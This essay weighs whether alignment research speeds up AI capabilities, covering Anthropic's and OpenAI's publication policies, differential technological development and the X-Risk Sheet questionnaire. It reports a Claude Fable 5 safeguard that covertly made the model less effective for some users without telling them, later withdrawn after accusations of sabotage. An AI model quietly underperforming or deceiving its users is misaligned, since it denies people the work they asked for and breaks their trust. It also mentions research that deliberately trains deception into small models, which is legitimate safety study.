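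Alignment science can also advance capabilities as a side effect. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published Hyena, a network design that they hoped would rival the transformer on long texts while using much less computation. They cited Anthropic's interpretability results as motivation for their design, and wrote that the work wouldn't have been possible without progress in mechanistic interpretability. Authors can be generous with credit, so this doesn't prove that Hyena would have come later without that progress. Still, interpretability researchers aim only to understand models, so hardly anyone sorting research by its aim would have held their results back.

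Anthropic recognised a different risk within its own alignment science. Its researchers deliberately train deception or strategic planning into small models to study how these traits might emerge. Anthropic said it didn't plan to do this with models capable of serious harm, a limit it needed because an experiment meant to improve safety can still be dangerous.

People who defend useful alignment methods can reply that developers adopt a method because it is useful, so a method with a large alignment tax may protect nobody. Suppose that ten developers each contribute a tenth of the total risk. One method halves a developer's risk but makes its product noticeably worse, so only one developer adopts it and the total risk falls by 5%. Another cuts a developer's risk by only a fifth but improves the product, so all ten adopt it and the total risk falls by 20%.

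This is a good reason to tolerate some externalities, but not externalities of any size. A method has to be good enough that developers don't mind using it, and beyond that point, further gains in performance increase adoption less and less. If those gains also bring dangerous systems closer, they may cancel the 20%. Finding out requires an estimate of both effects, and the label "alignment capabilities research" doesn't provide either. Anthropic may estimate them in its case-by-case reviews, but outsiders can't check how.

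### OpenAI's reasons for sharing

OpenAI put more weight on adoption. In *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu committed OpenAI to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". Their reasons were that OpenAI wanted to be transparent about how well its techniques worked in practice and wanted every AGI developer to use the world's best alignment techniques. They also thought that aligning AGI might be so difficult that all of humanity would need to work together on it.

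Like Anthropic, OpenAI hoped that the success of RLHF would attract investment. Leike and his colleagues pointed out how cheap the gains from InstructGPT had been, and put the human feedback at about 20,000 hours. They hoped this would lead other companies to spend more on aligning language models, and users to expect safer ones. They also valued the API for testing alignment techniques on a wide range of tasks that customers were willing to pay for. Through it they had already learned that some customers found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the original models, which public benchmarks hadn't shown.

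OpenAI's plan had three parts: training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate difficult work, and training them to do alignment research. On evaluation, OpenAI reported that people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model wrote criticisms for them. It didn't expect RLHF to be sufficient for AGI but regarded it as a core building block, so OpenAI and Anthropic defended the technique on much the same grounds. OpenAI also acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned.

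The statement has no category like Anthropic's for capabilities research withheld to avoid speeding up progress, and it doesn't specify when sharing an alignment technique would be unsafe. Suppose a new technique would make every competitor's chatbot much more useful. OpenAI wants every developer to adopt the best techniques, which is a reason to publish it. The condition about safety might be a reason not to, but the statement gives no way to weigh the two.

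### What Anthropic published and withheld in 2025 and 2026

Most of what Anthropic's alignment researchers have published since then fits the 2023 categories easily. In late 2025 they released Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools that automate tests of how models behave. In March 2026 they released AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, for comparing auditing techniques. All three are alignment science, and they probably give little help to someone who wants to train a stronger model.

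Other publications are harder to judge. In June 2025 the researchers introduced an algorithm for eliciting skills from pretrained models without human supervision. Lowe and Leike thought that InstructGPT's training had also mostly brought out existing skills. The agents that outperformed human researchers in April 2026 worked on an alignment problem, but many AI companies would like agents that can propose ideas, run experiments and improve on the results. Anthropic took the experiment as a sign that automating this kind of research was already practical. The algorithm and the agents both count as alignment research by aim, and both look like candidates for a capability externality.

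The best evidence of what Anthropic withholds comes from METR's report. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff, then redacted a lot of what METR wrote. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic also gave the second reason in 2023. As with Google DeepMind, an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed.

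Anthropic has also tried to sort its customers' requests. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card (a document on the model's abilities and risks) described safeguards that would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and make the model less effective without telling the user (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it did this because Claude was becoming more effective at accelerating AI research, according to a copy of WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. One critic in that article said the limits could hinder outside firms that test models for safety and reliability.

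*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The episode shows that sorting research by aim depends heavily on knowing the aim. Anthropic can ask its own researchers what a project is for, but it has to guess a customer's purpose from the request, and someone testing a model may ask for much the same help as someone building one.

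Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason, to prevent misuse. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model but gave access only to selected partners, because it thought the model was too good at cyberattacks for a broad release. The decision may also have slowed competition.

### Whether its releases sped up progress

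The argument over Anthropic's releases became heated in March 2024, when it launched Claude 3 and claimed that the models set "new industry benchmarks". *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post on the LessWrong forum, defended the launch. A commenter replied that Amodei had apparently left an investor believing that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Others who had spoken to Amodei or to staff reported similar impressions, but one employee remembered a looser strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models. The critics were relying on private conversations rather than a written promise.

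Anthropic's 2023 statement was weaker, because a company can generally refrain from publishing capabilities research, and be thoughtful about demonstrations, while selling the best model on the market. But Anthropic's stated reason, that it didn't want to advance the rate of progress, applies to products as well as papers. A strong model shows competitors what is possible and puts pressure on them to match it, even if they learn nothing about how it works. Anthropic seems to have had a similar concern when it held back the first Claude.

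Some critics object to Anthropic building frontier models at all. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who argued that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere about the risks, and Shapira agreed that its employees were, but people who are sincere about the risks can still speed up a race.

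In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its own pace came out two months later. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

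He also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic wouldn't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so the rule relies on much the same distinction as the 2023 categories. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that the company draws this line for itself, and that nobody outside it had seen the original date for pretraining. It also noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. But in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the post accepted that some delay had probably happened.

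Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. For example, it held back Mythos from February to June 2026, which he thought had probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but replies that it is also racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race. Both claims can be true. Finding out whether Anthropic has sped up the field overall would require knowing how fast OpenAI, Google and others would have moved without it, and METR's estimate covers only Anthropic's own pace.

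It would be easier to check whether Anthropic applies its categories honestly. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Such a team could check whether the projects that Anthropic exempts from the 14-day rule as safety work mostly make the next model more capable.

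## Weighing safety gained against capability gained: differential-progress tests

Anthropic's categories depend on what a project is for, whereas people who apply a differential-progress test estimate how much the project would advance safety and how much it would advance dangerous capabilities. They approve it if the gain in safety is larger.

### From weapons and vaccines to AI

The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which dealt with technology in general. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, at least when the work needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people could still affect how fast technologies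 arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

Bostrom regarded a development as neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, unless it comes from a responsible country. Equal help to both sides is therefore the break-even point for a differential test.

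In the same passage, he counted superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies most worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other risks. The version of the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* singled out technologies that "raise the level of existential risk". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction of the book for a university seminar, lists slowing the development of superintelligence among the policies to debate under the principle. So the principle alone doesn't settle whether faster AI is good, because that depends on which risks AI would add and which it would remove.

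Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which technologies arrive can matter enormously, even if people will eventually build everything feasible. For example, little forced people to invent vaccines after long sea voyages, and the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. This is a reason to reject the argument that such inevitability makes steering technology futile. Bostrom discussed and rejected that argument, according to *Differential technological development*, an online entry on the idea.

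Sandberg also reviewed past attempts to ban technologies. Some worked, such as a 1995 protocol that prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, and when a single authority made the decision, though none was completely effective. The most capable AI systems need large data centres, which would help a ban succeed, but many people want these systems.

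But it may be possible to change commercial demand. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) recasts the alignment problem as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, crucially including the market, with differential technological development. If a government made companies pay for the risks they create, some dangerous projects would no longer be profitable.

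In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the principle for governments, funders and companies. They suggested delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as electronic locks did for nuclear weapons from the 1960s. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. Alignment research would count as a safety technology.

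Sandbrink and colleagues say the principle can be used only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and they found that both are sometimes possible. Their claims for the idea later became more modest. The original 2022 abstract calls it a "responsible innovation principle", while a later revision calls it "one lens" for generating options that need wider consideration. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), also uses a new name for the idea.

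### A test for a single project

Vaccines and biological weapons are separate technologies, so a government can fund one and restrict the other. But a single alignment project may advance both safety and capabilities, and approving it means accepting both effects. One differential-progress test measures these effects in time, and the project passes if it brings adequate safety forward by more than it brings dangerous capabilities forward. Each effect counts only to the extent that others would not have produced it anyway.

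Let D be the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, and S the date when safety methods good enough to handle them are ready. The safety margin is D − S. If a project brings dangerous capabilities forward by *d* months and adequate safety forward by *s* months, the new margin is:

(D − d) − (S − s) = (D − S) + (s − d)

The margin grows if *s* is larger than *d*. Expressing both effects in months also avoids comparing units of safety with units of capability, which have no common scale.

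Discounting a project's effects for what others would have done anyway can reverse the verdict. The table shows three invented projects. In each calculation, the first number is how many months the project would bring the date forward if nobody else were doing similar work. The second is the share of that effect that others would not have produced.

| Invented project | Safety (*s*) | Dangerous capabilities (*d*) | Change in margin |
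|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 months | 4 × 0.5 = 2 months | −0.8 months |
| Detecting when a model lies | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 months | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 months | +2.3 months |
| Studying how a model stores information | 2 × 1 = 2 months | 5 × 0.2 = 1 month | +1 month |

Before the discount, the project on refusals passes the test because it advances safety by six months and capabilities by four. But every large developer wants its assistant to refuse dangerous requests, so others would have achieved most of the safety gain anyway. The team also found an unusual training trick that rivals were less likely to find soon, so the discount reduces the capability gain less than the safety gain, and the project fails.

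The study of how a model stores information has the opposite result. It suggests a better network design, but its net effect is still positive because several companies were about to find the same design, and others would have produced 80% of the capability gain anyway. If that share were 60%, *d* would be two months and the project would only break even.

A researcher who wants a project to pass a differential-progress test can claim that somebody else would soon have made the capability advance. The claim is often true, but the researcher has to apply the same reasoning to the safety advance. Otherwise almost any popular line of research will pass, because the researcher has discounted its harm heavily without discounting its benefit.

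Other groups would often have found the same thing later. If a competitor would have published the method three months afterwards, the project can't bring dangerous capabilities forward by much more than three months, because even moving the competitor's whole programme ahead by three months would bring them forward by at most three months. This gives an upper limit for *d*, and the same reasoning gives one for *s*.

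### When the slowest work can't be shared out

In 2022 Soares objected to a common defence of alignment research, that it advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thought most work defended this way did more harm than good, because it saved the wrong kind of effort.

In his simplified model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which adding researchers doesn't speed up. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves 24 years for work that takes 25, which is fatal even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

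A smaller example, also invented, shows how such a project can seem worthwhile when it isn't. Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away. Safety researchers need eight years for a series of steps that must be done in order, and seven years for other work that they can do at the same time. A project saves six of those seven years but brings dangerous AI three years closer. It passes a test that compares only these two numbers, because it saves twice as much time as it takes away. But the eight-year series, which would have finished with two years to spare, now has only seven years and can't be finished in time.

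The mistake is to count the six years as progress towards adequate safety. The eight-year series determines when safety is ready, so finishing the other work early doesn't change the date. In the notation above, *s* is zero and *d* is three years, so the project fails. Soares's objection therefore defeats a test that adds up safety work, but not one based on the date when safety is adequate. The second kind of test is harder to apply because one has to know which work is slowest.

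Soares's rule of thumb was that observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel work, while developing the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential. He pointed to the history of mathematics and physics, where a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old framework, finds a better one. He thought even 25 years was optimistic for several rounds of this process.

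He was more favourable to theoretical research like MIRI's, even where it might advance capabilities, because he considered its safety progress more sequential and thought mainstream researchers less likely to rush to use its results. MIRI's director had an obvious attachment to this kind of research, though he was also pessimistic about its chances. The division into 900 and 100 person-years is made up. Nobody has shown that alignment needs decades of conceptual work, and someone who expects careful experiments on real systems to be enough would count far more of the work as parallel.

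Soares also anticipated the reply that once dangerous systems are near, many more talented people will work on alignment and will have a real system to study. He accepted that this could add many researcher-years, but he expected only a handful of calendar years at that stage, too few for the sequential work.

The amount of work that must be done sequentially may change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited either by the amount of effort available or by people's ability to divide, coordinate and combine it, whichever is scarcer. Tools such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, ease the second limit. They might let safety researchers divide up work that now has to be done in sequence. Capabilities researchers can use them too, and may well have more computing power to run the agents.

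The same bottlenecks apply to capabilities. If the slowest step towards a dangerous system is building a data centre, an alignment project that saves AI developers a few months of programming may hardly affect when the system arrives. So a higher capability score doesn't necessarily bring D forward, just as a finished piece of safety work doesn't necessarily bring S forward.

### Four ways in which alignment work can speed up AI

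Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, apply differential progress to institutions that fund research in the public interest, such as governments and charitable foundations. They want progress on safeguards to be fast relative to progress on potentially dangerous capabilities. An alignment project makes things worse if it advances capabilities more than safeguards, which they call the relative progress problem. Safeguards include alignment, licensing rules and better defences against cyberattacks, so a funder that wants adequate safety sooner isn't limited to alignment research.

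They describe four ways in which alignment work can speed up capabilities.

1. It can make current systems more useful. Customers then pay more, which gives the developer more money to train the next model, and competitors may invest more as well. Researchers can also use the better system to develop its successor. Even work aimed purely at risk can do this, since developers will use a safer system in more places.
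2. It can produce insights that help people build stronger systems, as interpretability did for the designers of Hyena.
3. People who want to advance capabilities can get hold of its funding. They may describe their project as alignment, and the two fields need much the same computing power and expertise. This is most likely when a large programme has a broad scope and vague definitions.
4. It can make people more interested in building powerful AI, because arguments that AI is dangerous usually include the claim that it will be powerful. Worries about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

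Guest and colleagues doubted that the second and fourth routes have large effects at the margin. Many companies are already looking for capability insights, and the potential power of AI already gets plenty of attention.

The first route seems much more important but is hard to judge from a technical result. A method that adds little to a benchmark score may still turn an unreliable demonstration into a product people buy. The third route depends on how a funder runs its programme, so examining a finished method won't reveal it.

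Guest and colleagues recommend funding work that specifically reduces large-scale risks. Because such work can be hard to identify, they suggest asking outside experts and requiring applicants to explain in detail how their project reduces risk. Critics should then look for flaws in the explanation. If a finding would help both safety and capabilities, its discoverers could share it only with people who work on safeguards. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific openness and makes the finding harder to check and build on.

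They also suggest, for the fourth route, that developers commit to sharing the benefits of powerful AI, so that others feel less need to race, and that people who discuss AI risks avoid dwelling on military uses. These measures reduce the damage from a given project, so a funder can sometimes improve the balance between safety and capability without changing the research.

They consider the objection that putting so much weight on the balance today is a mistake because alignment research might become easier later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems and get more help from AI. In that case a good balance is less valuable now, but it will still become valuable at some point.

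Another of their concerns, on the safety side of the comparison, is that a partial improvement in safety can increase the danger. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from releasing a model and society as a whole would gain 20, but in a catastrophe the company would lose 100 and society 1,000. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, the company expects to lose 15 units and gain 10, so it doesn't release the model. Alignment researchers then reduce the risk to 5%. The company now expects to lose only 5 units, so it releases the model, although society expects to lose 50 and gain 20.

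Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. The valley is a good reason to define *s* by the date of adequate safety, because a method that makes a system only safe enough to sell may not bring that date closer. They propose licensing as one remedy, because a regulator could block a release that would benefit the company but harm everyone else.

### Preferring work that companies neglect

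A funder that can't estimate *s* and *d* can take a shortcut and prefer safety work that commercial developers wouldn't do anyway. Guest and colleagues give several reasons why companies might neglect work on large-scale risks:

- A company that spends heavily on reducing risks may fall behind its competitors.
- Users and benchmarks quickly show whether a system has become more useful, but it is much harder to see whether a catastrophe has become less likely.
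- A company may keep much of the profit from AI while other people bear much of the risk.

Public money may therefore achieve more on neglected problems, where easy progress is more likely to remain and companies are less likely to do the work anyway. Guest and colleagues suggest, for example, preventing systems from seeking unnecessary power, detecting unusual behaviour, and creating small models with alignment failures in order to study them. They also suggest work on honesty, though some of it makes products more accurate and so has commercial value. Reviewers of their paper sometimes disagreed with the examples. Guest and colleagues advise against funding only these topics, partly because the best opportunities may already have funding.

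The shortcut is useful because it is fairly easy to find out what companies are working on. But it addresses only the discount in the differential test. If nobody else is doing the research, its safety benefit and any capability gain both count in full. In the earlier table, the study of how a model stores information passed only because rivals were about to make the same capability advance. If nobody else had been interested in the topic, *d* would have been five months instead of one.

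Soares made a similar point about unusual research. It may be less likely to bring AGI forward, but if it does, the effect could be large, because nobody else would have had the idea for years. A 5% chance of bringing dangerous capabilities forward by two years and a 60% chance of bringing them forward by two months both amount to an expected 1.2 months. A funder that counts only the likely outcomes would miss the 5% risk.

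Companies may also neglect a topic because it is unpromising, and the list of neglected topics goes out of date. Anthropic now does some of this work, so a funder that chose it in 2023 because it was neglected would have to check whether it still is.

Guest and colleagues suggest that funders ask three questions about each project: (1) how much it would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, (2) how much it would increase those risks (by speeding up capabilities or in other ways), and (3) whether anyone can reduce the harmful effects. They direct these questions at programmes like those of the US National Science Foundation and ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research.

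These are sensible questions, but two reviewers could answer them in the same way and still disagree about whether to fund the project, because the questions include no common unit, minimum ratio or rule for what to do when experts disagree. A funder could make them easier to apply by asking applicants for facts that can be checked. For example, applicants could name the groups closest to the same result, estimate when those groups will publish, report how a similar method affected capability scores, and say which later safety work depends on their result.

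Having several funders makes both good and bad projects more likely to be funded. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when a project is beneficial, because only one funder has to recognise its value. But a project that would speed up dangerous AI also needs only one funder that wrongly thinks it would pass a differential-progress test.

### Which inputs one can estimate

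Even the assumption that bringing dangerous capabilities forward is bad depends on uncertain estimates. In *Differential technological development: Some early thinking*, a 2015 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Nick Beckstead used survey results in a simple model of global risks. He found that faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's overall exposure to the most extreme catastrophes. But the result was very sensitive to some numbers that are hard to estimate, and other plausible values could reverse it. Bostrom's 2002 argument has the same weakness, since it depends on how dangerous the other technologies would be in the meantime.

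People can sometimes foresee a technology's effects. Sandberg thinks this is easier when the risk comes from the technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release far more energy. But Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing his work on how surfaces reflect radar, and American engineers translated it and used it to build stealth bombers. Sandberg expects his approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are varied and unpredictable.

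Alignment methods fall somewhere between these examples. A small improvement to a familiar training method will probably affect the next model in a familiar way, but its effect on investment and later models is much less predictable.

The easiest number to estimate is how soon others would have produced the same capability gain. One can count the groups working on the problem, read their recent papers and check how often they have reached similar results at about the same time. Secret work makes the count too low, but the estimate is still a rough upper limit for *d*.

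Researchers can also run a pilot experiment to see how a method affects current models, then use a recent trend to convert the result into time. If the best models gain 12 points a year on some test, a method that adds one point is worth about a month of progress on that test. The conversion assumes that the test measures something relevant to danger and that the gain lasts in larger models. It leaves out the effects on revenue and investment. Even with hindsight, Christiano and his critic disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI.

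There is no comparable trend for *s*. Nobody knows how much work remains before safety is adequate or which part will be slowest, and people disagree about what would count as adequate. Researchers can measure whether a method reduces a particular kind of bad behaviour, but they can't convert that reduction into months without a view of everything else alignment requires. Those who think the current methods mostly need refinement will estimate a much higher *s* than those who, like Soares, think the field lacks basic concepts.

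A funder can still use the test without knowing *s*. Suppose a pilot and a survey of competitors put *d* between half a month and two months, after allowing for investment as well as possible. The project passes if it would bring adequate safety forward by more than two months, and fails if it would do so by less than half a month. Reviewers then only have to decide which range is plausible. If they agree that the project would save a year on the slowest part of alignment, they can approve it despite the uncertainty. If they think it would save about a month, they can't use the test to decide whether to fund it.

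## A questionnaire and paired measurements for individual papers

A funder applying a differential-progress test has to estimate how many months a project would save, and nobody has a good way to do this for safety. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended a more modest approach, in which researchers report how a method affects both a safety metric and correlates of general capability.

For an anomaly detector, the safety metric could be AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. The capability measure could be accuracy on ImageNet or, for an agent, its reward in Atari games. Nobody can measure general capability directly, but models that do well on such benchmarks tend to do well elsewhere.

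Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether people could use the method to increase general capabilities, even if its inventors used it for something else. Suppose a team finds a faster way to train networks and uses it only to train a lie detector. The assistant that the detector monitors doesn't get any better, but a rival could train its next model with the same method.

Researchers who report only a safety score can unintentionally mislead people. For example, a model can become more truthful by being right more often, by being better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), or by being more honest about what it holds to be true. Being right more often is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. In a post on open problems in AI safety, Hendrycks and a co-author said they deliberately chose honesty, a narrower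 goal than truthfulness, to avoid externalities. They still warned that lie detection could uncover a model's hidden knowledge and enable more advanced uses. Researchers who choose a narrow safety goal therefore still need to measure general capabilities.

### Why a literal ratio fails

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they don't give a formula. The obvious one divides the gain in safety by the gain in capability. This ratio is undefined in the case they like best, a method that improves safety without changing capability, because the denominator is zero.

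A negative ratio is also ambiguous. A method that raises safety by ten points and lowers capability by one has a ratio of −10, the same as a method that lowers safety by ten points and raises capability by one.

The ratio also depends on the units. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend thinking about reliability in nines. Success rates of 90%, 99%, and 99.9% are one, two, and three nines (for a success probability *p*, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p)). Suppose one method improves a safety filter from 90% to 99%, another improves a better filter from 99% to 99.9%, and each adds one point of capability. In percentage points, the ratios are 9 and 0.9, so the first method looks ten times better. In nines, both ratios are 1. Both units are valid, so someone could choose the one that favors a particular method.

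A plot in the same paper suggests a better measure, which is how far a new method raises a model's anomaly detection performance above the level expected from its accuracy. The plot shows anomaly detection AUROC against ImageNet accuracy for many image classifiers, and a line through the ordinary models gives the expected AUROC at each accuracy. On this trend, even perfect accuracy would give an AUROC of only about 88%, so getting a much better detector eventually requires something other than improving accuracy.

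If the line for ordinary models is s = a + b·c, where *s* is the safety score and *c* the capability score, a model's residual is s − (a + b·c). A method that changes the scores by Δs and Δc changes the residual by Δs − b·Δc. This change is the safety the method adds beyond what its capability gain would bring by default.

In this invented example, the line is s = 20 + 0.8c. Each method starts from a model on the line, with c = 50 and s = 60.

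| Invented method | New *c* | New *s* | Safety predicted by the line | Residual | Δs ÷ Δc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a bigger model | 60 | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Safety training that also makes the model more capable | 60 | 70 | 68 | +2 | 1 |
| Safety training with no effect on capability | 50 | 62 | 60 | +2 | undefined |
| Training that only makes the model less capable | 45 | 60 | 56 | +4 | 0 |

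The second method raises safety by ten points, but eight of them would have come with any equal gain in capability, so it beats the default by two. The third method also beats the default by two points, but without raising capability. A researcher who cares only about the balance between safety and capability should be indifferent between these two methods, while a more cautious one would choose the third. The residual is the same for both, so it helps to report the safety and capability measurements as well.

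The last row shows another reason. The model is no safer than before, but it has the best residual in the table because it became less capable, and less capable models are normally less safe. Someone who looked only at residuals could improve them by making models less capable.

The result also depends on the line. If its slope were 1.1 instead of 0.8, an ordinary model would gain 11 points of safety on the way from c = 50 to c = 60, and the second method would fall one point short. Researchers need a reasonable number of models trained without the method to draw the line. If those models typically lie three points above or below it, a residual of two could easily be chance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later studied how safety benchmarks relate to general capabilities across many models.

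### What questions 9 to 14 are meant to catch

The X-Risk Sheet has 15 questions. The first eight are about how the work might reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Questions 9 to 14 are about the safety-capabilities balance. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing, and tick a box for each of questions 11 to 14 if the answer is yes. The last question is for any remaining points.

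9. How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? This is meant to catch work whose authors can't make a case for it. The simplest case is that it helps safety and has no appreciable externality.
10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? Authors have to argue against their own paper, which should bring out drawbacks that they would otherwise leave out.
11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? This would catch a better image classifier that its inventors present as safety research.
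12. Does it help with any of a long list of general goals, such as efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions? This is meant to catch a contribution to something that many tasks depend on, even if the paper is about one narrow task.
13. Does general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predict the skill in people? If so, smarter models may acquire it without any safety research.
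14. Does safety improve alongside capabilities, or because of them? This is meant to catch work that makes models safer mainly by making them smarter.

The sheet has no score or pass mark, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. Some boxes are hard to interpret. Question 12 lists "classification" and "optimization", so a literal reader could tick it for almost any machine learning paper. Question 13 applies evidence about people to models, but a skill that correlates with education in people may not correlate with general capability in AI.

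The sheet for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, one of five examples in the appendix, shows how question 10 can help. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had built a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. On the sheet they acknowledged this as a contribution to capabilities, which a reader interested in the games might never have thought of. They nevertheless left question 12 unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. This was a judgement about the counterfactual effect, which the wording of question 12 doesn't mention.

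### Two completed sheets

Another example in the appendix covers *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with Thomas Dietterich. They found that training an anomaly detector on varied real-world outliers makes it much better at detecting kinds of anomaly that were not in its training data. The effect held for different detectors, datasets and domains.

They answer question 9 by saying that the work introduces no fundamentally new machine learning technique, and that anomaly detection mostly doesn't affect general capabilities. They mention that better estimates of what is unfamiliar could create an externality by improving active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label next. But they thought that active learning based on uncertainty wasn't very powerful at the time. They conclude that the work improves the balance.

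Under question 10, they add that totalitarian governments could use anomaly detection to entrench themselves. They leave question 12 unticked because there hadn't been much crossover between anomaly detection and active learning.

I find this verdict convincing, but it is weak evidence that the sheet works in advance. The paper on outlier exposure was published at a 2019 conference, so by 2022 its authors had had several years to see whether anyone used the method to improve capabilities. They relied partly on this hindsight when they cited the lack of crossover. The sheet also gives no figures for accuracy with and without outlier exposure, although they recommend this kind of measurement in the same paper.

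The second sheet covers *The Expertise Problem*, an RLHF paper from November 2022. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied what happens when the people giving feedback know more about some parts of a task than others. They used two simple control tasks and simulated teachers, each reliable only in certain situations. When the algorithm chose a teacher at random for each comparison, the agent earned an average reward of 396 for balancing a pole on a cart and 259 for making a simulated body walk. When it always chose the teacher with the most relevant expertise, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The results varied a lot between the five runs, especially for the pole, and with real people an algorithm couldn't directly identify the expert.

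Daniels-Koch and Freedman answered all of questions 9 to 14 in writing instead of ticking boxes, and conceded a good deal:

- They hoped that better RLHF would help AI with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as alignment research, so that it wouldn't fall too far behind on them. They called this outcome uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument.
- Reward modelling, the part of RLHF that learns what people prefer, had already brought remarkable improvements in generating text. Further progress could improve the best systems and hasten existential risk.
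- It could also reduce the expertise needed to train a model for a particular purpose, so more people could train one for antisocial ends.
- Their own experiments didn't directly advance any applied task. But the work might eventually make agents more helpful and better at research and sequential decisions.

They expected better reward modelling to reduce existential risk on balance, but weren't sure. They also thought the details of their paper were unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views on reward modelling in general. Readers therefore need a view on RLHF before they can judge this paper.

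The paired measurements wouldn't have helped much either. Reward on a control task is the same kind of measure as reward in Atari, which Hendrycks and Mazeika give as a correlate of general capability. In these experiments it is also the closest thing to a safety metric, because it shows how well the agent learned what its teachers wanted. The safety and capability measurements would therefore be the same number. This will happen whenever researchers measure alignment by how well a system does what people ask.

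### The alignment tax and the opposite reading

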